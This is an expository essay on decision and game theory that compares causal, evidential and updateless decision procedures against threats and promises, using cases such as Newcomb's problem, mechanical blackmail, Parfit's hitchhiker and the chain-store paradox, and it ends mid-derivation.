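# Which decision procedure does best in a world of threats and promises, and what acausal dependence has to do with it

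## What are threats, promises, policies and decision procedures?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choices will lead to. Game theory studies situations in which the outcome also depends on what other agents choose. Anyone who lives among other people will eventually face a threat, need someone to take their word for something, or deal with people who have already predicted what they will do. Both subjects apply to these situations, and some ways of making decisions handle them better than others. The question is which way does best on average across all the situations an agent might meet, weighted by how likely each one is.

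Much of the vocabulary for this comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote about bargaining and deterrence in the 1950s.

### Threats, warnings and promises

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used the word "threat" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. In his sense, a threat is a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, made by someone who would plainly prefer not to carry it out when the moment came. A homeowner makes a threat if she tells a trespasser that she will shoot him unless he leaves, when she would much rather not. Schelling suggested the word "warning" for cases where she says she will call the police, because she will want to call them anyway if he stays. A warning conveys true information about the speaker's incentives, and if the listener heeds it, both sides avoid an outcome that neither wanted.

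A promise (or assurance) is a declared intention to do something for someone, to your own disadvantage, in return for what they do first. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that people need promises wherever an agreement leaves someone an incentive to cheat. His example is a corporation's "right" to be sued, without which it would have trouble borrowing money.

Many tactics are both threats and promises, and Schelling admitted that the exact line between the two is not obvious. To get spies to give themselves up, a government has to threaten to hunt them down and also promise immunity to those who come forward, because without immunity they gain nothing by coming forward. Likewise, a robber's victim has a reason to pay only if he believes that paying will spare him.

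### Offers, and the baseline that separates them from threats

A threat and an offer can both have the form "I will do this if and only if you do that". The entry on coercion in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a robber, who will harm a passer-by unless she hands over her valuables, with a travel salesman, who will provide a holiday if and only if the customer pays. The proposals differ in whether the outcome the recipient likes less is worse than a baseline, meaning what would have happened without the other party. Without the robber, the passer-by would keep her valuables and come to no harm. Being harmed is worse than that, so his proposal is a threat. Without the salesman, the customer would have no holiday, which is also what happens if she turns him down, so his proposal is an offer. It also involves a promise if he takes the money now and has to supply the holiday later.

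The baseline is sometimes hard to identify. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick described a slave owner who beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day the owner says he will skip tomorrow's beating if and only if the slave performs some task. Kiener's *Coercion* sets out the two baselines that Nozick distinguished. The proposal is an offer relative to the statistical baseline (what normally happens), since the slave can now escape a beating he would otherwise have received, but it is a threat relative to the moral baseline (what ought to happen), since nobody should be beating him at all. Nozick took as the baseline whichever course of events the recipient prefers, which makes the proposal a threat. Critics have objected to giving the recipient's preferences that role, and one of them, Michael Gorr, asked why preferences should matter only when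 the two baselines differ.

Harry Frankfurt proposed something closer to the definition given above. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, explains his objection to Nozick with a merchant who raises his prices. The customers are worse off than they were in the normal course of events, yet the merchant has only made them a poorer offer. Frankfurt's alternative is a "subtraction baseline", which is how the recipient would have fared without the proposer. This works for the merchant, but with the slave owner the answer seems to depend on how much one subtracts. He is making a threat if one subtracts the owner himself, because then there is no beating, but an offer if one subtracts only his proposal, because then the beating goes ahead.

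For an agent working out how to respond, what a proposal is called may matter less than whether a known habit of refusing would have changed the proposer's behavior. In Nozick's case, the owner beats the slave whatever response he expects, so a known habit of refusing such proposals would not have spared the slave anything. A robber who foresaw a refusal, however, might not have attempted the robbery. Schelling's definition, on which someone making a threat announces something he would prefer not to do, fits the robber but not the owner, who shows no reluctance to beat the slave, since he does it every morning.

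### Credibility

Two small game trees show why threats and promises are hard to make. The numbers are utilities, which measure how much each party values an outcome. In the threat game, the threatener has demanded 10 from the target and said he will do harm worth 50 if the target refuses. Doing the harm would lower his own utility by 5.

```
Target
 ├─ pays ........................ target -10, threatener +10
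 └─ refuses ── Threatener
                ├─ does the harm .. target -50, threatener  -5
                └─ backs down ..... target   0, threatener   0
```

The target loses c if it pays the demand, and H (the harm) if the threatener carries out the threat. Here c is 10 and H is 50, and c is always less than H, because otherwise nobody would consider paying.

In the promise game, a borrower wants 100 for a venture that will bring in 150, and promises to give the lender 120 afterwards.

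```
Lender
 ├─ declines .................... borrower   0, lender    0
 └─ lends ── Borrower
              ├─ repays ......... borrower  30, lender   20
              └─ keeps it all ... borrower 150, lender -100
```

We can analyse such games by working backwards from the last move. Once the target has refused, the threatener can carry out the threat and lose 5, or back down and lose nothing, so he backs down. A target who foresees this refuses, and the threat achieves nothing. In the other game, once the borrower has the money, she can repay the loan and end up with 30, or keep everything and have 150, so she keeps it. The lender foresees this and doesn't lend, although a repaid loan would have left both of them better off. A threat or promise is credible when the other party has good reason to believe that its maker will follow through. Neither of these is credible, because at the last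 move its maker does better by not following through.

A threat that works never has to be carried out, but a promise that works has to be kept every time, at some sacrifice to whoever made it.

Schelling's solution for the threatener and the borrower was commitment, which means changing one's own incentives in advance, visibly and irreversibly. The simplest way is to attach a penalty to the tempting option. A threatener who would forfeit more than 5 by backing down will prefer to do the harm. The borrower needs a penalty of more than 120 for keeping the money, and a court can supply one, so the borrower benefits from being open to lawsuits. Schelling listed other devices. An insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private citizen because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents. Two parties who don't trust each other can split a large exchange into many small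 ones, so that neither ever risks more than one instalment.

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. Schelling held this view against the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who thought, roughly, that a threat has to hurt the target more. If the threatener's loss in the tree were 500 instead of 5, and he had really bound himself, the target would still compare a loss of 10 with a loss of 50, and would still pay. In Schelling's example, a man threatens to blow his brains out over someone's new suit unless he gets the last slice of toast. He gets the toast if the other person knows that he has arranged to have no choice. A larger loss does make it harder for the threatener to bind himself, because the penalty would have to exceed 500, and it makes any mistake more harmful.

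### Acts, policies and procedures

Schelling observed that an ordinary commitment fixes a course of action, while a threat fixes a course of reaction. The threatener announces how he will respond to each thing the target might do, which in decision theory is part of a policy.

Suppose a shopkeeper can receive two kinds of letter, a threat demanding money and a supplier's offer to deliver goods now for payment later. Throwing away a demand on Tuesday is an act. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make, such as "refuse demands, and pay suppliers who have delivered". With two kinds of letter and two possible responses to each (pay or don't pay), there are four policies, and Tuesday's act is compatible with two of them. A decision procedure is the algorithm she uses to choose her acts. She may estimate the consequences afresh each time a letter comes, while her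 brother may follow instructions their father wrote on a card. If the card agrees with her estimates in every case, they have the same policy but different procedures, and someone who saw only the letters and replies could not tell which of them had replied.

The distinction matters because other people often respond to what they expect an agent to do, as well as to what she does. An extortionist deciding whether to write to a shopkeeper would like to know what she would do with his letter, and a supplier deciding whether to deliver would like to know whether she would pay his bill. Each of them is a predictor, a party that acts on a forecast of what the agent will do.

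### The value of a procedure

To compare procedures one needs a single number for each. Let an environment be a complete description of a situation the agent may face, including how others in it respond to the agent. Let the prior be the probabilities that the agent gives to environments before it observes anything. The value of a procedure D is then

V(D) = Σₑ P(e) × U(D, e)

where P(e) is the prior probability of environment e and U(D, e) is the utility that D obtains there. In words: for each environment, multiply its probability by what the procedure gets in it, and add up the results.

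This example uses two environments, built from the trees above. In one, an extortionist has bound himself to go through with the threat, whoever the target is. In the other, a lender predicts perfectly whether each borrower would repay, and lends only to those who would. The threat environment has a prior probability of 0.2 and the loan environment 0.8.

| Procedure | Threat (0.2) | Loan (0.8) | Value |
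|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses threats, repays loans | −50 | 30 | 14 |
| Pays threats, keeps loans | −10 | 0 | −2 |

The procedure that would keep the loan gets 0 rather than 150, because the lender never lends to it. It does better than the other procedure only when it faces the threat, where it loses 10 instead of 50. If the two priors are swapped, the order reverses, and the procedure that would keep the loan comes out ahead, with a value of −8 against −34. The two procedures tie when the probability of the threat is 3/7, or about 43%, so their ranking depends on the prior.

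A procedure that paid when threatened and also repaid loans would beat both of these at any prior strictly between 0 and 1. But this is only because the example contains no extortionist who leaves people alone when he expects them to refuse. It is much harder to say whether any one procedure does best across a realistic list of environments.

### Two rules for choosing, and Newcomb's problem

V(D) is a measure for someone comparing whole procedures in advance. An agent in the middle of a situation has to pick an act, and philosophers have mostly argued over two rules for doing so. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that, taken as evidence, indicates the highest expected value. For an act a, possible outcomes o and utilities u(o), the quantities to maximise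 are

CDT: Σₒ P(a □→ o) × u(o)

EDT: Σₒ P(o | a) × u(o)

P(a □→ o) is the probability that o would come about if the agent did a. P(o | a) is the conditional probability of o given that the agent does a. The two usually agree, because an act is mostly evidence for what it brings about. They differ when a choice is evidence of something it cannot affect.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which is named after the physicist William Newcomb and which Nozick introduced to philosophers in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

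An agent that follows EDT treats its choice as evidence about the forecast. If it takes only the opaque box, the million is there with probability 0.99, for an expected $990,000. If it takes both, it expects 0.99 × $1,000 plus 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. So it takes one box, and it would do the same with any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

An agent who follows CDT reasons that the contents of the opaque box are already settled. If it assigns probability q to the million being there, it values taking only that box at q × $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000 more. It therefore takes both, whatever q is. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% favoured taking both boxes and 31.2% favoured taking one.

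Acausal dependence is any link between an agent's choice and something the choice does not cause, such as the predictor's earlier forecast. Some theorists treat the link between choice and forecast as purely evidential. Others treat it as subjunctive dependence, in which the agent and the predictor both rely on the same function, as two calculators do when they work out the same sum.

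## How do agents who choose one act at a time fare against threats and promises?

An agent that follows CDT or EDT chooses one act at a time. It takes what it has already observed as given and picks the remaining option that its rule ranks highest. This is usually sensible, but the agent can do worse when other people have already acted on a forecast of its choice, because the choice can no longer influence them. Two cases, one with a threat and one with a promise, show this most clearly.

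### Mechanical blackmail

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) describes a case called mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would incriminate both herself and the agent, and she has written a program that will publish it, at a loss of 1,000,000 to each of them. Once she starts the program, only a payment of 1,000 from the agent within 24 hours can stop it. She wants the money but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay, and she predicts perfectly. When the program starts, it also sends the agent a letter demanding payment, which the agent has now received.

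Unlike the threatener in the earlier game tree, this blackmailer can't back down at the last move, because she has handed that move to a machine. The agent is therefore certain that the harm will follow if it refuses. Here c is 1,000 and H is 1,000,000.

An agent following CDT compares the effects of its two options. If it pays, it loses 1,000. If it refuses, the program publishes the information and the agent loses 1,000,000. The blackmailer has already started the program, and neither act can change that, so the agent pays.

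One might expect an agent following EDT to do better, as it does in Newcomb's problem. But there its choice was evidence about a forecast that it didn't yet know. Here it has read the letter, so it already knows that the blackmailer forecast payment and started the program. The values it compares are

E(u | letter, pay) = −1,000

E(u | letter, refuse) = −1,000,000

so it pays too. (Strictly, the second value is undefined if the blackmailer never makes a mistake, because nobody who gets the letter refuses. If the agent allows for a tiny chance of error, the value is as shown. If it doesn't, paying is the only option it considers.)

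The blackmailer can follow this reasoning too, so she predicts that both agents will pay, starts the program, and takes 1,000 from each. She would not have blackmailed an agent that was sure to refuse.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) had earlier described a similar case, in which the target is an artificial agent that trades stocks. An AI researcher who has obtained the agent's source code can release a virus that will crash the market, costing him and the agent at least $150 million each, unless the agent sends him $100 million within a day. He releases it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The harm here is only one and a half times the demand, rather than a thousand times, but an agent following CDT still pays. EDT agents are also vulnerable to XOR blackmail, which doesn't work on CDT agents, but the two do equally badly against the plainer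 kind of blackmail.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

The promise case is named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert and would lose 1,000,000 by dying. A driver offers it a lift to the city if it agrees to go to a cash machine when they arrive and give her 1,000. She cannot make it pay once they are there, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy.

Once they have arrived, neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent pays. The CDT agent is already safe and will stay safe if it walks away, so the only relevant effect of paying is that it will have 1,000 less. The EDT agent also takes its safety as given, so learning that it was going to pay would only be bad news.

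Both agents can work this out while they are still in the desert, so they can't honestly give the promise the driver asks for, and she will almost certainly notice and drive off. Knowing themselves well is a disadvantage here, because an agent that wrongly believed it would pay could promise sincerely, get the lift, and then keep the money.

This is the loan game again, except that the driver judges the agent's sincerity, whereas the lender forecast repayment. Many people feel sure that the hitchhiker ought to pay, but that feeling may be partly moral, since the driver has just saved the hitchhiker's life. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the case with Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor has put $1 million in the second box only if she forecast that the agent, seeing it there, would leave the $1,000 in the first box. Leaving the $1,000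 corresponds to paying the driver, yet some philosophers would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that intuitions this sensitive to how the story is told don't deserve much trust.

The utilities in these examples should include everything the agent cares about. If the agent would feel ashamed of cheating the driver, and the shame would be worse for it than losing 1,000, then paying has the better effects and a CDT agent pays. The difficulty arises for agents who, all things considered, would prefer to keep the money.

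### Buying a commitment device

Suppose that before the blackmailer or the driver makes her forecast, someone offers to sell the agent a device that will commit it to refusing the blackmailer or paying the driver, such as a deposit that it would forfeit if it did otherwise. The deposit has to be larger than 999,000, the difference between the harm and the demand, to stop the agent from paying the blackmailer. It only has to be larger than 1,000 to make the agent pay the driver.

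Both agents would buy the device if it were cheap enough. The CDT agent would buy it because having it would cause a different forecast, and the EDT agent would buy it because doing so would be evidence of a different forecast. How much they would pay depends on how accurate the forecasts are.

| Case | Expected result without the device | Expected result with it | Most the device is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
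| Blackmail, perfect predictor | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Blackmail, with a 0.09% chance of wrongly predicting payment | −1,000 | −900 | 100 |
| Hitchhiker, driver right 99% of the time | −990,000 | −10,990 | 979,010 |

In the second row, the blackmailer 9 times in 10,000 mistakes an agent that would refuse for one that would pay, and the agent loses 1,000,000 each time. If she made such mistakes more than 0.1% of the time, the device would do more harm than good. The third row assumes the driver is as good at recognising honest promises as lies. An agent with the device then has a 99% chance of losing only the 1,000 and a 1% chance of being left to die by mistake.

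Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a rival to CDT and EDT, count this willingness to buy the device against both theories. They argue that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as though you had, without paying for the device. They also expect a correct theory of rational choice to endorse its own use, but a CDT agent that foresaw such a case and could rewrite itself would stop following CDT in that case.

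Some causal decision theorists accept all this and don't regard it as a fault. Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce, who hold that it can be rational to want one thing now and do another later. This is more reasonable than it may sound, because buying the device keeps the blackmailer away, while refusing to pay after the letter has arrived only gets the information published. On this view, someone who would happily buy the device has no reason to act as though she had it when she doesn't.

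The comparison with the lock is imperfect. A burglar tries the door, but the blackmailer acts on a forecast of what the agent will do, so she would leave alone any agent that was certain to refuse, with or without a device. It is therefore good to be such an agent. But this implies that an agent already holding the letter should refuse only if an act is rational whenever it comes from the decision procedure it would have been best to have, and a causal decision theorist has no reason to grant that.

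Joyce has also argued that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, and one could say the same of the blackmailer, who spares only those who would give up 1,000,000 to save 1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that Newcomb's predictor cares only about what people will do, not how they decide. The same is true of the blackmailer, so it is hard to dismiss the losses as a penalty on one particular theory. But this doesn't settle which act is rational after the letter has come.

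The agents' willingness to buy a device shows that they expect, in advance, to do worse in these cases by choosing act by act. This is enough to lower V(D) for their procedures wherever such cases have some prior probability and no device is available.

Devices are often available. An agent that could be threatened by letter could even arrange never to read its post, since a blackmailer who foresaw this would have no reason to start the program. But the agent has to think of the danger in time and find a device that costs less than it saves, and the other party has to take the device into account. An agent that has made itself unable to pay will lose the full 1,000,000 if its blackmailer hasn't noticed.

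### Refusing in order to deter later demands

Even without a device, an agent may have a causal reason to refuse if other people will see what it does. Suppose that refusing one demand would deter n later ones, each of which the agent would otherwise have paid. Refusing now costs H, where paying would have cost c, so the extra cost is H − c. The later saving is n × c. Refusing therefore has the better effects if

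n × c > H − c

and it is certainly worthwhile if n × c exceeds H. In the threat game from the first section, with a demand of 10 and a harm of 50, the extra cost is 40, and the agent should refuse if doing so would deter five later demands. For the $100 million demand on the trading agent, deterring one more demand of the same size would be enough. In mechanical blackmail it would take 1,000.

The agent will rarely know how many demands are coming. If each demand it pays has a probability r of being followed by another, it can expect r / (1 − r) later demands, and the condition simplifies to r > 1 − c/H. So r has to be above 0.8 in the threat game, above 1/3 for the trading agent, and above 0.999 in mechanical blackmail.

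Keeping a promise can benefit an agent in the same way. The borrower in the first section gains an extra 120 by keeping the money, and each later loan she takes and repays is worth 30 to her. She has a causal reason to repay if doing so will bring her more than four later loans.

These sums assume that one refusal deters later threateners. Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, raised a problem for that assumption. A chain store has branches in several towns, and in each town in turn, a possible competitor decides whether to open a shop. If a competitor enters, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. The economists Kreps and Wilson later took up the problem and gave the parties these payoffs, where a is greater than 1 and b is between 0 and 1.

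| What happens in one town | Competitor | Store |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor stays out | 0 | a |
| Competitor enters, store shares | b | 0 |
| Competitor enters, store fights | b − 1 | −1 |

The store is much like someone who receives one demand after another. Sharing the market is like paying, and fighting is like refusing and suffering the harm. It seems obvious that the store should fight the first few competitors to frighten off the rest.

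In the last town, however, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share, and the last competitor enters. In the second-to-last town, the store's response can't change what will happen in the last one, so it has no reason to fight there either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so every competitor enters. Selten called this a paradox because it conflicts with how a store would plausibly behave, and he thought that explaining what people do in such situations would need a theory of limited rationality. If a CDT agent faces a known number of threateners, all of whom know its payoffs and how it reasons, the same argument implies that refusing deters nobody, so n is zero.

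Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found an answer that doesn't require anyone to be irrational. In their model, there is a small chance that the store is tough, meaning that it does better by fighting than by sharing, and only the store knows whether it is. An ordinary store that shares the market reveals that it isn't tough, so every later competitor will enter. If it fights, it loses 1, but the next competitor still has to worry that it might be tough.

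The competitors are numbered backwards, so competitor 1 is the last. Kreps and Wilson describe an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, competitor n stays out if it thinks the probability that the store is tough is above bⁿ, and enters if it thinks the probability is below bⁿ. Since b is less than 1, bⁿ shrinks quickly as n grows, so even a slight suspicion that the store is tough keeps competitors out when many others are still to come.

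In their example, b is 1/2 and the competitors start with a probability of 1/10 that the store is tough. For the fourth competitor from the end, bⁿ is 1/16, which is less than 1/10, so this competitor and all earlier ones stay out. For the third from the end, bⁿ is 1/8, so that one enters. An ordinary store would fight it with probability 1/3. Including the chance that the store is tough, the probability of a fight is 40%, so the competitor expects to gain 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 by entering. If the store does fight, the probability that it is tough rises from 1/10 to 1/4, and the next competitor is indifferent between entering and staying out. With 100 competitors, the first 97 would stay out. If the initial probability were only 1 in 1,000, the store would still deter all but the last nine.

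An agent that chooses one act at a time can therefore have good causal reasons to refuse early demands, as long as threateners can't rule out that it would rather suffer the harm than pay. How far this carries over to blackmail depends on the stakes. Because a is greater than 1, the store recovers the cost of a fight by deterring a single competitor. A victim of mechanical blackmail would have to deter 1,000 demands to make up for refusing one, and few people can expect that many.

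Threateners have reputations too. In a second model, Kreps and Wilson let a single competitor enter repeatedly and made the store unsure of the competitor's payoffs as well. Each side may then keep fighting in the hope that the other will give up first, even if it is almost certain from the start that fighting will hurt both in the short run.

### Cases that these remedies don't reach

Reputation doesn't help an agent whose conduct nobody else will see, or one that has no later dealings to protect. The hitchhiker may be in both positions. It will probably never meet the driver again, and nobody else knows what it promised her. It could have used a commitment device, but only if it had arranged one before it got lost or found one in the desert. The same goes for someone who receives a single, unexpected blackmail letter and has not prepared for it.

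Soares and Fallenstein also constructed a case, called retro blackmail, in which a CDT agent has the chance to bind itself in time and turns it down. The set-up is the same as for the trading agent, except that the researcher makes his forecast from a copy of the agent's original source code. After he obtains the copy, but before he decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay. The researcher knows this and tries to forecast from the old code whether the agent will do so.

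If the agent were going to rewrite itself, the researcher would foresee that and not release the virus. But the agent follows CDT, so it reasons that nothing it does now can change its old code or what the researcher concludes from it. If he is going to release the virus, he will do so whether or not the agent rewrites itself, and the agent will then be better off if it can still pay. So it leaves itself as it is, and the researcher, foreseeing this, releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein add that an agent convinced the virus was coming might pay as much as $49 million to avoid being rewritten, because the change would turn a loss of $100 million into a loss of $150 million.

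## Which policy does best across a mix of threats and promises?

In policy selection, an agent chooses a whole policy at the start instead of choosing one act at a time. It uses its prior to work out the value of each available policy and picks the one with the highest value. When it later observes something, it does the act the policy assigns to that observation, without asking again which act looks best. Such an agent is updateless because it keeps using its prior instead of updating its probabilities on what it observes.

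Take mechanical blackmail and Parfit's hitchhiker, and suppose for now that the blackmailer and the driver both predict perfectly. The agent may find itself holding a blackmail letter or standing safely in the city, and in each case it can pay or not pay, so it has four policies. Count being left in the desert as 0 and a rescue as worth 1,000,000. If the agent is equally likely to meet the blackmailer and the driver, the values are:

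| Policy | Meets the blackmailer | Meets the driver | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse threats, keep promises | 0 | 999,000 | 499,500 |
| Pay threats, keep promises | −1,000 | 999,000 | 499,000 |
| Refuse threats, break promises | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pay threats, break promises | −1,000 | 0 | −500 |

An agent that uses CDT or EDT to choose each act separately pays the blackmailer but not the driver, which is the worst of the four policies here. An updateless agent refuses the blackmailer and pays the driver. It would do the same under any prior that gave both meetings nonzero probability, but only because neither predictor makes mistakes.

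### Why policy selection cannot do worse by the prior

An agent that chooses an act after each observation still has a policy, however it reasons, because the full list of its responses is one. The updateless agent also considered that policy and chose whichever had the highest value, so by the prior it does at least as well. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point by noting that an agent that selects policies can always act as though it were choosing after each observation, but the reverse isn't always true.

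Most of the time the two methods agree. Suppose that the probability of each observation x is the same whatever policy the agent has, and that what happens after x depends only on the act the agent then takes. The value of a policy π is then

V(π) = Σₓ P(x) × E(U | x, π(x))

Each observation has its own term in this sum, so the agent gets the highest total by choosing the best act for each observation separately, as it does when it chooses after observing. The formula doesn't apply to mechanical blackmail, because the probability of getting a letter there is 1 for an agent that would pay and 0 for one that would refuse.

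A similar argument shows that an updateless agent has no reason to avoid information, as the agent in the last section did when it arranged never to read its post. A new observation makes more policies available and removes none, since the agent can still choose a policy that ignores it. The value of the best policy therefore can't fall. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with an EDT agent that would pay for a blindfold when facing two transparent boxes. There are exceptions when other people respond to what the agent is able to see. For example, if a blackmailer threatens everyone who can read, regardless of how they would respond, even an updateless agent has a reason not to learn to read.

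The guarantee covers only the average under the prior, so the best policy can still do badly in a particular environment. It also doesn't account for the computation needed to find the policy, and it assumes that nobody rewards or punishes the agent for the way it reasons. Most importantly, the agent has to be right about how other people's behaviour varies with its policy. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a version of CDT that selected policies would still pay in their retro blackmail case, because the researcher bases his forecast on the agent's old code and the agent would treat that forecast as fixed whatever policy it chose.

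### Updateless decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein trace policy selection to the philosopher David Gauthier, who argued for it in 1994. Later writers mostly build on the computer engineer Wei Dai's version. *Timeline of decision theory* dates his proposal to 13 August 2009 and notes that he didn't yet call it updateless decision theory (UDT).

Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes an AI whose decision algorithm receives a string X, containing all of the AI's memories and sensory data, and returns a string Y. Dai treats the world as a program that runs this algorithm, perhaps in several places, since a predictor might be running a copy. The AI doesn't know which program its world is, so it considers many. For each possible Y, it estimates how these programs would run if the algorithm returned Y on input X, and it returns the Y with the highest expected utility. It never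 uses X to revise the probabilities of the programs.

His first example is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced earlier that year. A predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. Suppose the agent starts with $100 and the predictor is always right. An agent that would pay ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, or $5,050 on average, while an agent that would refuse has $100 either way. Once the coin has landed heads, an agent that updates on this sees only a $100 loss and refuses. An updateless agent pays, because it still gives the tails outcome a weight of one half. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes this attitude with the phrase "You're all your copies at once."

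An updateless agent still responds to evidence. In another of Dai's examples, balls are drawn one at a time from an urn that starts with five red and five white. Before each draw, an AI states the probability that the ball will be red, and it scores more for giving a high probability to what happens. It does best by stating the proportion of red balls left, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball has been removed. Ordinary updating gives the same answers. An updateless agent reaches them by choosing, from the start, a policy whose answers depend on which balls have been drawn.

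Dai's original proposal chose the best output for one input at a time, and he later noticed that this could go wrong. The entry *Updateless Decision Theory* on LessWrong, the discussion site where he published the proposal, gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers it a choice of $10 or $20. They also simulate what the agent would have said if the coin had landed the other way, and they pay nothing if the two answers differ. The agent should say $20 in both cases. But to evaluate an answer to heads, it must estimate what it would say to tails. If it thinks it would say $20 with probability t, then saying $20 is worth 20t and saying $10 is worth 10(1 − t), so it says $10 whenever t is below 1/3. An agent that assumes t is this low for both sides of the coin will say $10 each time, so its assumption will prove correct and it will get only $10. It can avoid this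 if it realises that its two answers must match, but the original procedure doesn't guarantee that it will.

Dai's solution, which he published in February 2010, was to choose the entire map from inputs to outputs at once. LessWrong calls the two versions UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. The later one always says $20, because "say $20 whatever the coin shows" is a single item on its list, and nothing else on the list is worth more. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the calculation as

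EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

where f is an input-output map, E is a possible history of the world, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements f. The agent finds the map f\* with the highest value, and on receiving input X it returns f\*(X). This is the formula for V(D) from the first section, with policies in place of procedures. As McAllister observes, an agent that remembers f\* never needs to calculate an expected utility again, although the initial calculation may be enormous. With two possible replies to each of 30 kinds of letter, there are already more than a billion maps.

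Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a form of functional decision theory (FDT) that chooses policies. The version in their paper chooses single acts, but they say the difference doesn't affect the cases they discuss there.

### Acting as you would have bound yourself to act

The philosopher Christopher Meacham made a similar proposal in 2010. He considered a decision theory defective if its followers would act differently from how they would have bound themselves to act, given the chance. Barnett explains in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* that Meacham's agent avoids this defect by evaluating comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem it might ever face. It values them by its "ur-priors", the probabilities it ought to have had before it had any evidence. It then follows the best strategy, which is usually how it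 would have bound itself to act. Barnett objects that Meacham says little about why a rational agent should go back to those probabilities, and the choice of prior does matter a great deal.

Barnett also discusses a case, based on an idea of Hilary Greaves's, in which acting as though you had committed yourself is a mistake. A gym membership costs $600 and is worth $550 to the agent. Anyone who registered interest last year gets $100 off, but the agent can't remember whether it registered. The best plan last year was to register and then join, for a gain of $50. But if the agent joins without having registered, it loses $50. If it assigns probability g to having registered, its expected gain from joining is 100g − 50 dollars, so it should join only if g is above 1/2.

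Barnett answers that the agent should choose only among policies for the decision it now faces, and treat its earlier conduct as an uncertain fact about its environment. This also matters for blackmail, because an agent may have resolved to refuse all threats and yet suspect that it once gave in. If blackmailers base their forecasts on its record, it should expect more of them to predict that it will give in.

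### When refusing threats is the best policy

Blackmailers make mistakes, and some don't bother to predict what their target will do. Suppose a proportion q of potential blackmailers are unresponsive, meaning they threaten the agent whatever they expect it to do. The rest are responsive, but if the agent's policy is to refuse, a fraction e of them wrongly predict that it will pay.

An agent that pays gets a letter from every potential blackmailer and loses c each time. An agent that refuses gets a letter with probability q + (1 − q)e and loses H each time. Refusing is therefore the better policy exactly when

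q + (1 − q)e < c/H

The right-hand side is the demand as a fraction of the harm, and it varies widely between the cases discussed so far.

| Case | Demand (c) | Harm (H) | Refusing is better if a refuser gets threatened less often than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical blackmail | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 time in 1,000 |
| Threat game in the first section | 10 | 50 | 1 time in 5 |
| Trading agent | $100 million | $150 million | 2 times in 3 |

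The trading agent should refuse to pay even if half of all potential extortionists would threaten it regardless of its policy and the other half misjudge it 30% of the time. It would then face a threat 65% of the time and lose $97.5 million on average, compared with $100 million if it always paid. For the victim of mechanical blackmail, refusing is better only if it prevents almost all threats.

The 0.09% error rate in the last section comes from an example by Yudkowsky and Soares. Their blackmailer always tries to predict, so q is 0. Her error rate is just below the limit of 0.1%, so an FDT agent refuses. They then say that the agent pays if the error rate is 0.011%, which is evidently a slip for 0.11%. Refusing would cost only $110 on average at 0.011%, and would be much better than paying, but it would cost $1,100 at 0.11%.

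The formula assumes that responsive blackmailers always recognise an agent that would pay. If they fail to recognise such agents as often as they misjudge agents that would refuse, then refusing is better when the error rate is below c/(c + H). In mechanical blackmail that limit is 1 in 1,001, so the correction hardly matters. In the threat game it lowers the limit from 1/5 to 1/6.

An agent can't estimate q by looking only at who has threatened it, because q is a proportion of all potential blackmailers, including those who never threaten it. Suppose that 5 in 10,000 potential blackmailers are unresponsive and that the others misjudge a refuser 4 times in 10,000. An agent that refuses will find that about 56% of its letters come from unresponsive blackmailers and 44% from blackmailers who misjudged it. It may well conclude that its policy deters nobody, although more than 99.9% of potential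 blackmailers have left it alone. In mechanical blackmail it should still refuse, because its average loss is just under 900.

### When keeping promises is the best policy

Let b be the value of a rescue and k the payment that the agent promises in return. Suppose that the driver misjudges people at the same rate ε whether they would keep the promise or break it. An agent that keeps its promises gets a lift with probability 1 − ε and then pays, so its policy is worth (1 − ε)(b − k). An agent that breaks them gets a lift only when the driver makes a mistake, so its policy is worth εb. Keeping promises is better when

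(1 − ε)(b − k) > εb

which rearranges to

ε < (b − k) / (2b − k)

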